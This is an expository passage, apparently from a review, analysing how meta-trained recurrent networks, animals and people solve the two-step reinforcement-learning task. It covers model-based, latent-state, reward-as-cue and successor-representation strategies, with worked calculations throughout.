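Now take a learner that tracks p in the same way but never consults the transition probabilities. From long experience it has stored two values for action A. When state a is the better one, A earns a reward on 74 percent of trials, and when b is the better one, A earns a reward on 26 percent. The learner weights the two stored values by the probability of each latent state:

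Q(A) = 0.74 × p + 0.26 × (1 − p)

Suppose an observer starts with p at 0.5 and sees one reward in state a. After allowing for a possible reversal, the observer raises p to 0.88. The planner calculates V(a) = 0.804 and V(b) = 0.196, so Q(A) = 0.8 × 0.804 + 0.2 × 0.196 = 0.682. The learner with stored values also gets 0.682, from 0.74 × 0.88 + 0.26 × 0.12.

The two results agree for every value of p, because both formulas simplify to 0.26 + 0.48 × p. The results for action B also agree. If the two learners also expect the same reward in each second-stage state, they will produce identical prediction errors throughout the task. The errors would differ only if the transition probabilities changed, because the planner could recalculate at once while the other learner's stored values would be out of date. Those probabilities never changed in this experiment.

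The regression compared a planner that inferred the latent state with a model-free learner that kept one value for each first action. It did not include a learner that inferred the latent state and then used stored values, so it could not distinguish planning from latent-state inference, however close the match.

A close match is also less surprising because training pushes the critic's estimates toward the rewards that follow. Any network that has learned to predict reward well in this task will have prediction errors like those of an accurate reference algorithm, because both estimate the same quantity from the same history. The match is evidence that the critic's estimates take account of which state currently yields more reward, but it doesn't show how the network computes them.

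Another simulation in the 2018 paper gives some reason to think that networks of this kind do track latent states. The task, based on an experiment with monkeys, had two targets, only one of which gave a reward at any time, and they sometimes switched roles. After a trained network encountered the change at one target, its prediction error for the other target changed too, before it had any new experience with that target. Wang and Kurth-Nelson also plotted the main patterns in the activity of one network. At the start of each trial, the activity fell into separate clusters according to which target was rewarded, and it moved abruptly to the other cluster after a reversal.

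This task had no second stage and no probabilistic transitions, so the result does not establish what the two-step networks did. It does show that the same type of network, trained the same way, can form a clear representation of a latent state. In 2025, researchers retrained a two-step network and examined its activity to address the question more directly.

### A purer pattern than people show

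People usually show a mixture of model-based and model-free patterns in the two-step task, but the networks showed no such mixture in either their choices or their prediction errors. Wang and Kurth-Nelson note this difference and list as an open question how to interpret evidence that the brain has both a model-based and a model-free system.

Differences in experience could account for part of the gap. The networks trained only on this task, for a million trials before the test, while the participants of Daw and colleagues completed 201 trials after a short practice. The training objective also had no penalty for complexity, so it did not favor a simple habit over a strategy that earned more reward by taking account of the transition. People bring habits from other settings, may misunderstand the instructions, and may not find a more complicated strategy worth the effort.

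The tasks also differed in that the original version has no single two-valued latent state to track. Rats that practice the reduced version extensively also show a mainly model-based pattern. The networks' purely model-based pattern may therefore reflect the task and the amount of practice as much as any difference between networks and brains.

Changing a network's memory can change which strategies it learns. In *Episodic Control as Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Ritter, Wang and colleagues (2018) gave a recurrent network a store of its own past activity, which it could retrieve when a familiar cue returned. They tested it on a two-step task in which a cue from an earlier trial could reappear and make that trial's outcome relevant again. The trained network showed the usual model-based pattern and also used these individual memories, as people do in a similar task. The added memory did not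 explain people's model-free tendency.

### Two networks, one under pressure to stay simple

In *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024) offer one explanation of how reward training could produce both patterns. Their method, minimum description length control (MDL-C), trains two recurrent networks together and penalizes one of them for complexity. Matthew Botvinick co-authored this paper and both papers by Wang.

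The method borrows a principle from statistics. The best model of some data is the one that gives the shortest total description, counting both the model itself and whatever the model gets wrong. In MDL-C, the data are the agent's own behavior. The two networks have the same structure and receive the same inputs. The default network proposes a set of action probabilities, π₀. The control network replaces them with its own set, π, and the agent acts on π. Training increases this quantity:

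expected reward − λ × [L(π₀) + L(π | π₀)]

L(π₀) measures the complexity of the default network, L(π | π₀) measures how far the control network departs from it, and λ weights both terms relative to reward.

Moskovitz and colleagues limit complexity with variational dropout, which adds random noise to the default network and favors solutions that tolerate a lot of it. Connections that work despite heavy noise cannot carry much detailed information, so the default network tends to keep only simple regularities.

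The cost of departing from the default is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another:

L(π | π₀) = sum over actions of π(action) × log[π(action) / π₀(action)]

Suppose the default network behaves like the model-free learner in the opening section's worked trial, and the control network like the model-based one. After a common transition and a reward, the default network repeats the action with probability 0.78 and the control network with probability 0.68, so this cost is only about 0.03. After a rare transition and a reward, the probabilities are 0.78 and 0.32, and the cost is about 0.48. The cost is substantial only after rare transitions, where the two learners disagree. This arrangement can be worthwhile if the extra reward on those trials exceeds the cost.

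In *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, an earlier version of the same work, Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023) varied the weight of the complexity penalty in the two-step task and three other tasks. With a heavy penalty, the default network gave almost equal probability to every action, so the control network had to depart from it often. With a light penalty, the default network was nearly always right but complex. The total description length was lowest at the intermediate weight where the training objective and the measured total coincide. That minimum confirms that training optimized its objective, but it is not independent evidence that brains strike the same balance.

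Moskovitz and colleagues used a version of the two-step task in which the transition probabilities also reversed occasionally, with a cue marking each change. This widens the gap in complexity between the model-based and model-free patterns, because a player has to interpret each outcome in light of the current transitions. With some settings, the control network showed the model-based pattern and the default network showed the model-free one. When they removed the control network, so that the agent acted on the default network alone, its behavior became less model-based. They compare this with experiments in which disrupting the prefrontal cortex reduced model-based control in people.

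This clean division does not reproduce the mix of model-based and model-free choices that people make. The agent acts on the control network's output, so its choices here are model-based, like those of the single networks trained by Wang and Kurth-Nelson. The model-free pattern appears only in the default network's output, or in the agent's choices after the control network is removed. Moskovitz and colleagues had to change the settings to get mixed choices from the intact agent, and they then found intermediate patterns across much of the range they tried.

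The clean division also depends on the network's parameter settings. The 2023 version says that it appears "under certain parameterizations". In the 2024 version, Moskovitz and colleagues call these "carefully-chosen" and report that either network could show a mainly model-based, model-free or perseverative pattern. (Perseveration is the tendency to repeat an action regardless of reward.) MDL-C can therefore fit the mixture that people show, but it does not specifically predict it. The two-step data would be strong evidence for MDL-C only if there were an independent way to choose its settings.

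Other experiments provide some support for the second network. People in the two-step task tend to repeat their last choice regardless of its outcome, and rats did the same in a two-armed bandit with drifting reward probabilities. MDL-C agents also showed this tendency on the bandit task, but agents trained only to maximize reward did not.

Moskovitz and colleagues also simulated contingency degradation, a procedure in which reward first depends on an action and later arrives whether or not the subject performs it. Like animals, the MDL-C agent was slower to give up the action after long training. With more training, the default network came to favor the rewarded action, which increased the penalty on the control network for choosing differently. Removing the default network reduced this inflexibility. Lesions to the dorsolateral striatum, a region associated with habit, have a similar effect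 in animals.

These results are relevant to why a system might contain a simple process alongside a more complex one, but the complex one need not plan. "Model-based" again describes a pattern of choices, which Moskovitz and colleagues measured with a regression on the previous trial's transition and reward. The cued reversals make the task more demanding than the one in the 2018 paper, because a single rule for responding to outcomes would fail whenever the transitions changed. But a network trained on both sets of transitions could learn a separate rule for each and use the cue to choose between them.

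## Simple strategies that look like planning

A subject can produce the transition-outcome interaction without working out where either first-stage action leads. Akam and colleagues showed this by simulating learners with known algorithms and running the usual analyses on their choices. An ordinary model-free learner produced the interaction because of a flaw in the analysis. Two other strategies, reward-as-cue and latent-state inference, produced it because they use the place where a reward arrived to decide what to choose next. Most of the simulations used the reduced task, where A usually leads to state a and B to state b.

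### An artifact of the stay-probability analysis

The simplest model-free learner ignores the transition when it updates its values, yet its stay probabilities can depend on both reward and transition. They depended on reward alone in the opening section's worked trial because both values started at 0.5, but the two values are rarely equal over a long series of trials. When Akam and colleagues ran this learner on the reduced task, its stay probabilities showed a clear interaction between reward and transition (P < 10⁻¹⁰), and the effect held over a wide range of learning rates and inverse temperatures.

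The learner responds to a reward in the same way after a common transition as after a rare one. Any difference in its stay probabilities must therefore come from values that already differed when the trial began. Akam and colleagues explain this in two steps:

1. The values at the start of a trial predict whether the learner will choose correctly, meaning that it picks the action that usually leads to the better state. A large gap in favor of the chosen action usually reflects good evidence, so the choice is likely to be correct. When the gap is small, or when the softmax rule happens to select the lower-valued action, the choice is more often wrong.
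2. Correct and incorrect choices tend to lead to different events, as the table shows.

| Choice | Common, reward | Rare, no reward | Common, no reward | Rare, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Incorrect | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |

A planner tends to repeat its choice after the events in the first two columns. These events follow 80 percent of correct choices but only 20 percent of incorrect ones, so sorting trials by transition and outcome also sorts them by how much the learner preferred its action beforehand.

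The size of this effect can be calculated from the learner's success rate. A correct choice earns a reward with probability 0.68 and an incorrect one with 0.32, so a learner that wins on 59.4 percent of trials must choose correctly about 76 percent of the time. Among its choices that end in a reward, 93 percent are correct when the transition was common, but only 44 percent when it was rare. When a reward follows a common transition, the learner usually favored the action already, and the reward strengthens that preference. When it follows a rare transition, the reward often goes to an action that the learner had rated no higher than the alternative.

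The artifact depends on a difference in reward between the two states. It disappeared when Akam and colleagues fixed both reward probabilities at 0.5, and it returned when they fixed them at 0.8 and 0.2. Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, had already warned that the artifact could arise when one action starts with a large advantage and the reward probabilities change slowly, but the later simulations showed that slow change is not necessary. In the original task the artifact was detectable but very small, because outcomes in that task reveal very little about which action is better. Akam and colleagues therefore do not think the artifact undermines the earlier human studies.

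Smittenaar and colleagues had proposed fixing the regression by adding a predictor for whether the last choice was correct, which accounts for the learner's general tendency to repeat correct choices. With this predictor, the model-free learner's interaction was no longer significant (P = 0.67), while the model-based learner's remained but shrank by about a third. Part of the model-based learner's apparent interaction had also come from its values at the start of the trial.

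When reward probabilities drifted, correcting with a simple correct-or-incorrect predictor removed only part of the artifact, so Akam and colleagues had to use the size of the difference in reward probability instead. The added predictor also overlaps with the interaction, so researchers may need more data to separate the two reliably. Still, the corrected regression rules out the standard model-free learners, because none of the versions that Akam and colleagues tried, including those that pass credit back in stages, gave a positive interaction.

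### Reward as a cue

The reward-as-cue strategy passes the corrected regression, because its choices really do depend on the combination of transition and outcome. The learner treats the end of each trial as a signal for the next choice. There are four possible signals, or cues: a reward in a, a reward in b, no reward in a, and no reward in b. The learner stores a value for each action after each cue, eight values in all, and updates them by the ordinary model-free rule:

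Q(cue, chosen action) ← Q(cue, chosen action) + α × [r − Q(cue, chosen action)]

Here the cue comes from the previous trial, and r is the reward on the current trial. With enough experience, the learner chooses A after a reward in a or no reward in b, and B after a reward in b or no reward in a.

Suppose the agent has just chosen A. After a common transition to state a, it stays with A if rewarded and switches to B if not. After a rare transition to state b, it switches to B if rewarded and stays with A if not. A planner would have the same preferences after all four trial types. Wang and colleagues had this kind of mechanism in mind when they suspected that their 2016 network was not planning.

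Unlike the values in ordinary model-free learning, the stored values do not need to change when the reward probabilities reverse, because a reward in a favors A in every block. When Akam and colleagues fitted the reward-as-cue learner to choices simulated from a planner, the best-fitting learning rate was only about 0.003. Once it has learned these values, the learner can act on what amounts to a fixed habit and needs to remember only one trial.

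A lagged regression distinguishes this strategy from planning, because the strategy depends only on the previous trial, while the influence of earlier trials on a planner's choices fades smoothly.

The strategy also earns a moderate reward. Within a block, each outcome indicates the better state with probability 0.8, so a learner that strictly follows the rule chooses correctly on 80 percent of trials. Allowing for a poor first choice after each reversal, it should win on about 60 percent of trials. This win rate is well below the planner's 64.9 percent, and it agrees with the finding that the rule earned more reward than the plain model-free learners.

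Akam and colleagues consider the strategy plausible in heavily trained animals, which readily learn to use sights, sounds and smells as signals for action. It is less likely in people who play about 200 trials after hearing the rules. The link between where a reward occurred and the best next choice becomes clear only over many reversals, and instructions about the transitions encourage people to plan.

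### Latent-state inference

A learner can overcome the short memory of reward-as-cue by combining evidence from many trials. Latent-state inference does this by tracking p, the probability that state a is currently the better one. After each outcome, the learner applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence:

p′ = p × L(a) / [p × L(a) + (1 − p) × L(b)]

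L(a) is the probability of the observed outcome if a is the better state, and L(b) is its probability if b is. The learner then allows for the possibility that the states swap before the next trial, which it assumes happens with probability ω:

p ← (1 − ω) × p′ + ω × (1 − p′)

Take the trial in which the learner chooses A, makes a rare transition to b and receives a reward. It begins with p = 0.5, and it knows that the better state gives a reward with probability 0.8 and the worse one with probability 0.2. A reward in b therefore has probability 0.2 if a is better and 0.8 if b is better:

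p′ = 0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2

The probability that b is the better state is now 0.8. A 2.5 percent chance of reversal lowers it to 0.975 × 0.8 + 0.025 × 0.2 = 0.785. The learner then applies a fixed rule, choosing A when a is more likely to be the better state and B when b is, so it picks B without evaluating where B leads.

The next table gives the result for all four trial types, again starting from even odds after a choice of A.

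| What followed the choice of A | Probability that a is better | Next choice |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | 0.785 | A (stay) |
| Rare transition, reward | 0.215 | B (switch) |
| Common transition, no reward | 0.215 | B (switch) |
| Rare transition, no reward | 0.785 | A (stay) |

The version that Akam and colleagues simulated follows this rule but picks the other action with a small fixed probability, ε. Starting from even odds, its choices match those of reward-as-cue after one trial, but the two strategies can differ after more trials. For example, two rewards in a row in b raise the probability that b is better to 0.914. If b then gives no reward, the probability falls only to 0.715, and the learner still chooses B, whereas a reward-as-cue learner would switch to A at once. After just one reward in b, a failure there would lower the probability to 0.478, and both learners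 would switch.

The fixed rule already contains the connection between actions and states, so these calculations do not use the transition probabilities. Choosing B when b is better works only because B usually leads to b, but the learner can follow the rule without representing that reason.

Akam and colleagues assumed that the learner already knew which action is best in each latent state, and did not simulate how it learns this rule. Their results therefore show how such a learner would behave after long training, not how readily a subject would come to use the strategy.

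Its behavior closely resembled the model-based learner's in every standard analysis. The interaction appeared in the stay probabilities and remained after the correction for correct choices. In the lagged regression, the influence of earlier trials faded gradually, as it does for a planner. Even in the original task, which has no simple two-valued latent state, a learner that assumed one behaved much like a planner.

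Akam and colleagues could distinguish the latent-state and model-based strategies by fitting models to the choices. In their long simulated sessions, the model that had generated the data always fitted best, and the differences in fit between these two learners were small but clear. But real experiments have far fewer trials, and a subject may mix strategies or follow one that no fitted model describes exactly.

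A better fit would not necessarily show that a subject looks ahead, either. The model-based learner in this comparison updates the two second-stage states separately, so a reward in b leaves its value for a unchanged. The latent-state learner treats the same reward as evidence against a. The two models also use different rules to turn their estimates into choices. Model fitting can detect both differences, but neither concerns whether the learner uses the transition probabilities.

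The strategy is plausible because people and animals make similar inferences in other tasks. Akam and colleagues point to reversal tasks, in which humans and monkeys learn that the task switches between two conditions and infer which one is in effect. They also suggest that latent-state inference could explain a result from Economides and colleagues, who gave people extended training on the original task. Doing a demanding second task at the same time normally reduces model-based choice, but it no longer did after this training. The participants may have replaced planning with a fixed rule, or they may have become faster planners.

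### When planning pays

How much reward each strategy earns affects whether a subject has reason to learn it. In the original task, planning earned no more than model-free learning, and Akam and colleagues found that neither did significantly better than a learner that chose at random at the first stage and learned only at the second. The changes made in the reduced task let planning earn more than model-free learning, but latent-state inference, which only looks like planning, earned about as much as planning did.

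Kool and colleagues took a different approach to making planning pay. They identified five features of the original task that keep its benefit low:

- The reward probabilities stay between 0.25 and 0.75, so the options are often nearly as good as each other.
- The probabilities change so slowly that a model-free learner can keep up.
- Rare transitions sometimes take a planner to the state it was trying to avoid.
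- Each second-stage state offers two options, which makes it likely that both states contain a reasonably good one.
- A single win or loss says little about the underlying probability of reward.

Removing any one of these features alone helped little. Kool and colleagues simulated all 32 combinations and found that changing all five made the relationship between planning and reward about 230 times as strong as in the original task.

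In the resulting task, each trial begins with one of two pairs of spaceships. In each pair, one ship always flies to a red planet and the other to a purple one. The player gains or loses points at each planet, and the amount drifts over time. Because both pairs lead to the same planets, a planner can use what it learned from one pair when it next faces the other, while a simple model-free learner has to learn the value of each ship separately. The task uses this difference to distinguish the two kinds of control, since it has no rare transitions.

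Kool and colleagues recruited 406 people online, gave each of them either this new task or the original one, and analyzed data from 381. In the new task, people with a higher model-based weight, w, earned more relative to chance (r = 0.55). In the original task, the relationship was weak and not significant (r = 0.10). The median weight was also higher in the new task, at 0.48 compared with 0.27. This suggests that people plan more when planning earns them more, although the new task also had deterministic transitions and negative rewards, either of which might have encouraged planning for other reasons.

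Earlier trials still influence stay probabilities in the new task. If one planet has been good for a while, a model-free learner learns to favor the ship that leads to it in each pair, so its choices can seem to generalize from one pair to the other. Kool and colleagues therefore relied on fitted models, which account for the whole history of rewards.

They also had two reservations about the reduced task. First, planning greatly benefited only learners with low learning rates and little randomness in their choices. Second, people might learn to predict the alternating blocks, which would make their behavior harder to interpret. Latent-state inference is one way to exploit that regularity. Independently drifting rewards make this harder, but a subject could still memorize which ship to take when a given planet seems better.

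### Successor representations

Another way to avoid planning at the moment of choice is to store predictions about future states in advance. A successor representation is a table of how often the learner expects to visit each state in the future, counting later visits for less. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, studied how much apparently model-based behavior such a table can explain. The learner combines the table, M, with a second set of stored numbers, w, that give the reward expected in each state:

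V(s) = sum over states s′ of M(s, s′) × w(s′)

The learner can build up M from experience by a rule much like the one for values. After moving from state s to state s′, it corrects the whole row of predictions for s:

M(s, ·) ← M(s, ·) + α × [1(s) + γ × M(s′, ·) − M(s, ·)]

The term 1(s) counts the current visit to s, and γ is the discount factor. The error in brackets is in expected visits, not reward. Because M and w are separate, only w has to change when rewards change, and the values of earlier states can then be computed with a single sum.

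For the two-step task, the learner needs a version with a row for each action. The trial ends after the second stage, so without discounting the row for A simply contains the probabilities of reaching a and b:

Q(A) = 0.8 × w(a) + 0.2 × w(b)

This is the model-based learner's formula. If the learner also updates w(a) and w(b) directly from the rewards in those states, it will reproduce the planner's choices exactly after all four trial types, so its stay-probability plot, corrected regression and lagged regression will all match the planner's. Russek and colleagues conclude that the basic successor representation is sufficient to explain model-based behavior in two-step tasks, although their simulations used mazes.

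The maze simulations show where the strategy matches planning and where it fails. In one, the learner explored a maze and then repeatedly experienced a reward at a single location, without traveling there. It could immediately find the shortest path from the start, as a planner would and a model-free learner would not. In another, it learned a path to a reward and then experienced a new wall only from the position next to it. A planner would have taken a detour at once. The successor learner corrected its predictions for that position but not for the positions leading up to it, so it still headed for the wall.

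The table's predictions also depend on how the learner behaved in the past, so a new goal can make them wrong. *The successor representation subserves hierarchical abstraction for goal-directed behavior*, a study of people moving through a virtual museum, describes the same limitation. Russek and colleagues built a version that recalculates M from one-step transitions before each choice. It could solve the detour, but still failed when a large new reward appeared in a part of the maze that the learner had stopped visiting. A further version solved this problem too, by replaying stored experiences between choices and updating its predictions for the best available actions. With too little replay, it behaved like the basic version.

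The two-step task cannot reveal these weaknesses because its first action leads directly to the state where the reward may come, so there are no intermediate states whose predictions could be out of date. If the transition probabilities changed, a successor learner and a planner that learns the transitions would both have to update the same two numbers for each action. In longer tasks, people seem to share some of the successor learner's limits. Russek and colleagues report earlier work in which people adjusted less well to changed transitions than to changed rewards.

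### Action sequences

Planning can also be mistaken for model-free behavior. Dezfouli and Balleine argue that people join actions into sequences, such as pressing left and then right, and choose the whole sequence as a unit. The second press then follows the first regardless of which second-stage state appears.

Suppose a player presses left and then right, passes through a rare transition, and wins. If the player credits the win to the sequence "left, right", the player is more likely to repeat that sequence, and therefore the first press, on the next trial. The same happens after a common transition, so wins raise the probability of repeating the first press (the stay probability) and losses lower it, whatever the transition. This pattern is the usual mark of model-free learning, even though the player chose the sequence by considering its expected outcome. If the player sometimes plans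 single actions and sometimes chooses sequences, the stay probabilities will show the mixture of model-free and model-based patterns that people typically produce.

Sequences produce a distinctive pattern at the second stage. After a win, a player who repeats the first press should also tend to repeat the second, even in a different second-stage state. Dezfouli and Balleine found this pattern in 15 people tested for 270 trials each. The repeated second presses were also faster, as expected if the player had already chosen them. A family of models with sequences fitted the choices better than a family that mixed model-free and model-based control of single actions.

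*Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (Morris and Cushman, 2019) showed that this explanation depends on how players represent the end of a trial. It works if they distinguish only a "win" state from a "no win" state, because the final state is then the same whichever path led to the win. If each second-stage choice leads to its own final state, a planner can identify which state was rewarded and which action sequence is most likely to reach it again. In simulations with separate final states, a planner that used action sequences no longer showed the model-free reward effect (P = 0.57).

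Morris and Cushman encouraged people to represent the task in this second way by giving rewards from −5 to 5 points and showing which choice had produced them. The 96 people in the analysis still showed a reward effect regardless of transition. They also showed the faster, repeated second presses that indicate sequences.

A second experiment, with 197 people in the analysis, added a red state that each first-stage action led to on 20 percent of trials. A reward there gives a planner no reason to change its first choice, because both actions are equally likely to lead back to it. But people became more likely to repeat the action that had preceded the reward. The signs of sequences appeared after common transitions but not after visits to the red state, which suggests that people selected the sequences by planning and single actions partly by model-free learning.

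The evidence for both processes is reasonably strong, but some of it is inconsistent. In the first experiment, model fitting did not clearly favor a model with sequences over one without them. Morris and Cushman also acknowledge that a planner with mistaken beliefs about the task could produce the same reward effects.

Unstable estimates of transition probabilities can also hide planning, even when there are no sequences. Akam and colleagues simulated a model-based learner that revised these estimates after every trial. When it revised them slowly, its choices looked like those of an ordinary planner. With a high learning rate, a single rare transition from A to b could make it estimate that A usually leads to b. A reward in b then made it more likely to choose A, so its choices showed a large effect of reward and a much smaller interaction between reward and transition.

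The reduced task has only one action at the second stage, so it largely avoids the problem of sequences. However, it gives subjects more reason to learn latent-state inference.

### Whether latent-state inference is model-based

Researchers agree on what a latent-state learner computes but classify it differently. Wang and Kurth-Nelson noted that such a learner has a model of the rewards but does not look ahead through the transitions.

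Akam and colleagues follow a standard textbook definition in which model-based learning uses a model to predict the next state from the chosen action. Latent-state inference is not model-based by that definition, but they call its latent states "a form of world model" because tracking them lets the learner approximate the results of planning without the computation that planning requires. They add that the distinction between model-based and model-free learning may be better understood as a spectrum.

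Researchers also disagree about how to define "model-free." Morris and Cushman define a model-free learner as one that does not store or use information about where actions lead. A latent-state learner with a fixed rule nearly meets this definition, although its rule indirectly reflects the transitions. Kool and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which a model-free learner represents neither transitions nor rewards. A latent-state learner does not meet this definition because it represents rewards, and it does not meet their definition of model-based learning because it does not plan.

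Successor representations raise a similar question. Russek and colleagues note that a learner can acquire one with a model-free type of update, but say that the result is "arguably not really model-free" because the representation is itself a long-run model of transitions. Unlike a latent-state learner, such a learner has information about where its actions lead and uses it when it chooses.

These differences matter when researchers use "model-based" to mean that a subject plans. Akam and colleagues give the example of a commuter who has learned one route to work for rush hour and another for quieter times. The commuter must infer the traffic conditions to choose a route, but does not have to compare the routes again each morning. Akam and colleagues say this choice has much in common with a habit, because reinforcement could have taught the commuter which route to take in each condition.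 It is more flexible than the habits in devaluation experiments only in that it responds to a condition the commuter has inferred.

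## What the trained network computes

The 2018 comparison of prediction errors could not distinguish a network that plans from one that infers the latent state. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, trained new networks on the reduced task and examined how the networks' preferences changed after each trial. The changes resembled those of a learner that tracks a single belief about the latent state more than those of a model-based learner that adjusts values by prediction errors. This evidence is more detailed than a stay-probability plot because a network outputs the probability of each action, whereas an experimenter can see only which action an animal took.

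### The retrained networks

Ji-An and colleagues trained five networks from different random seeds. Each had 48 LSTM units and learned by advantage actor-critic, like the 2018 networks. The transition and reward probabilities were the usual ones for the reduced task. The transition probabilities stayed fixed, while the better and worse states swapped with probability 0.025 on each trial. Each trial was divided into three time steps, so that the network received the last reward, the choice and the second-stage state at different times.

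The trained networks earned 0.64 rewards per trial, compared with 0.5 for random choice and 0.68 for an agent that always knows the correct action. They must have chosen correctly on about 89 percent of trials. The reward-as-cue strategy would earn about 0.60, so the networks used more than one past trial.

### How to read a preference-change plot

The plot starts from the log-odds of the two actions, or logit:

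L(t) = log[P(A) / P(B)]

L is zero when the network is indifferent, positive when it favors A and negative when it favors B. The change after a trial is:

ΔL(t) = L(t+1) − L(t)

For example, if the probability of choosing A rises from 0.5 to 0.8, L rises from 0 to 1.39. Each trial becomes one point, with L on the horizontal axis and ΔL on the vertical axis. The point's color shows the trial's action, second-stage state and outcome. Ji-An and colleagues call this plot a phase portrait, a term from the mathematics of systems that change over time.

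Three features of the plot describe how a learner updates its preference:

- **Where the points cross zero.** At this preference, L*, the event changes nothing. If the crossing is stable, repeating the same event brings the preference there.
- **Whether the points form a straight line or a curve.** A learner with a constant learning rate moves a fixed fraction of the way toward L* each time, so ΔL = α × (L* − L), which is a falling straight line. A curve means that the effective learning rate depends on the current preference.
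- **Whether the points for one event lie on a single line.** They do if the current preference is all that the learner carries forward. If the same preference leads to several different changes, the learner must have retained something else about the past.

### Why the candidates produce different plots

A Bayesian learner's belief is naturally expressed as the log-odds that state a is the better one, log[p / (1 − p)], where p is the probability that a is better. Bayes' rule then becomes addition. A reward in a is four times as likely if a is the better state (0.8 against 0.2), and so is no reward in b, so each adds log 4, or about 1.39. A reward in b or no reward in a subtracts the same amount. Because the better state can reverse, the learner then moves its belief slightly back toward even odds.

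The steps look unequal in the plot because the Bayesian model that Ji-An and colleagues used applies the softmax rule to the probabilities p and 1 − p. Its logit is therefore proportional to 2p − 1, not to the log-odds of the belief. A step of 1.39 in log-odds changes p much more when p is near 0.5 than when it is near 0 or 1.

The simplest model-based learner in the comparison also has one variable. It assumes that the two second-stage states have opposite values, V(b) = −V(a). A reward moves the value of the visited state a fraction α of the way toward 1, and a non-reward moves it the same fraction of the way toward 0. The learner then combines the values with the transition probabilities, which makes its logit proportional to V(a).

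The table compares the two on a scale from −1, the strongest possible preference for B, to 1, the strongest possible preference for A. The value learner has a learning rate of 0.4, chosen for illustration.

| Preference before the trial | Bayesian: reward in a, or no reward in b | Value learner: reward in a | Value learner: no reward in b |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | +0.28 | +0.76 | +0.36 |
| −0.5 | +0.64 | +0.60 | +0.20 |
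| 0 | +0.57 | +0.40 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +0.30 | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| 0.9 | +0.03 | +0.04 | −0.36 |

A reward in A is least expected when a learner strongly favors B. The value learner then makes its largest change, because its prediction error is largest. The Bayesian learner changes only slightly, because one contrary outcome is more likely to be chance than a reversal. Plotted against the preference before the outcome, the Bayesian learner's changes follow a hump-shaped curve, while the value learner's fall on straight lines.

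The learners also differ after a non-reward. For the Bayesian learner, no reward in b supports choosing A as strongly as a reward in a does. For this value learner, any non-reward weakens the current preference, even if the learner prefers A and the non-reward came in b.

Ji-An and colleagues also tested a model-based learner with a separate value for each state, like the one in the opening section. After a reward in a, its change in preference is proportional to 1 − V(a). Values of 0.9 and 0.7 for the two states produce the same preference as values of 0.3 and 0.1, but the change is seven times as large in the second case. The learner's points therefore spread over a band instead of forming a single line.

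### What the plots showed

The trained networks' preference changes looked like those of the one-variable Bayesian model fitted to the same behavior, not those of either model-based learner. This judgment is based on the overall pattern of the plots, but earlier work by two of the same researchers supports it with fitted models.

In a conference abstract, *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, Ji-An and Mattar (2022) fitted model-free, reward-as-cue, model-based and latent-state learners to the action probabilities of trained networks. The model-based and latent-state families fitted best, but only the latent-state predictions were consistent with the networks' probabilities trial by trial, so a model can fit well overall and still get the individual updates wrong.

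Ji-An and Mattar also found that the networks' internal activity fell into groups according to the second-stage state and the reward on the last trial. Within each group the trials formed a curve, and a trial's position along the curve roughly matched the probability of each action. Further training brought the activity closer to a latent-state representation.

The 2025 study adds three qualifications. The most important for anyone who trains such networks is that, before training converged, the network's representations differed substantially from every known cognitive model. If a researcher stops training early, the network may therefore already earn reward, but by some other procedure.

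Even after convergence, the network was not an exact Bayesian learner. The same preference could lead to a range of updates, which appeared in the plot as parallel lines where the Bayesian model has one. Ji-An and colleagues call this a history effect, because the network's record of past inputs distorts the inference. For example, a Bayesian learner that starts from even odds has the same belief after a reward in a as after no reward in b. The activity groups in the 2022 abstract suggest that a network distinguishes these two cases, so its next update could differ slightly between them. A learner with two separate values also produces a range of updates, so the evidence for the Bayesian account is the shape of the curves.

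The networks also behaved differently from animals on the same task. Ji-An and colleagues fitted very small networks to the choices of rats and mice, and the resulting plots did not match those of the reward-trained networks. A resemblance between a network's stay probabilities and a rat's, like the one reported in 2018, is therefore weak evidence that the two learn the same way.

### Why reward training favors a belief

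*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains how Bayes' rule can emerge from the way training samples tasks, even if the training algorithm doesn't contain the rule. The program picks a task at random and hides its identity, so the network can respond only to the history it has seen. Training rewards the response that works best on average across the episodes that share that history. Those episodes contain each possible task in the proportion given by Bayes' rule.

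If the network visits state b at the start of 1,000 episodes of the two-step task, and b is the better state in half of them, about 400 visits will be rewarded in that half and about 100 in the half where a is better. So b is the better state in 80 percent of the rewarded visits. If no reversal follows, choosing B after a rewarded visit will earn another reward about 61 percent of the time, and choosing A about 39 percent. The training algorithm only has to strengthen the action that earns more after this history. The network then learns to make the same choice as a Bayesian learner, although the algorithm never calculates the 80 percent.

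The same argument applies to longer histories. After any history h, the best policy chooses the action with the highest value in:

Q(h, action) = sum over tasks of P(task | h) × Q(h, action | task)

The last term is the expected future reward from that action if the task were known and the best policy were followed afterward. The network cannot store a separate response for every possible history, so it needs a sufficient statistic, which is a summary of the history that keeps whatever matters for future choices. For a coin with an unknown bias, the numbers of heads and tails are enough, and their order is irrelevant. For the two-step task with known rules, the single number p is enough, which is why a one-variable model can approximate the trained network so closely.

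Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with an LSTM of 20 cells trained to predict sequences of ten coin tosses. When they plotted its memory states in two dimensions, the states formed a lattice much like a diagram of the possible counts of heads and tails. But the training objective does not penalize a network for remembering more than it needs, so two sequences with the same counts may leave it in different states. Different random seeds may also produce different internal structures. The history effect in the two-step networks fits this prediction.

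Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) ran a broader test in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. They trained LSTMs on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits whose optimal behavior they could calculate. The trained networks behaved almost identically to the optimal agents. Ten training runs differed early on but ended with nearly the same behavior.

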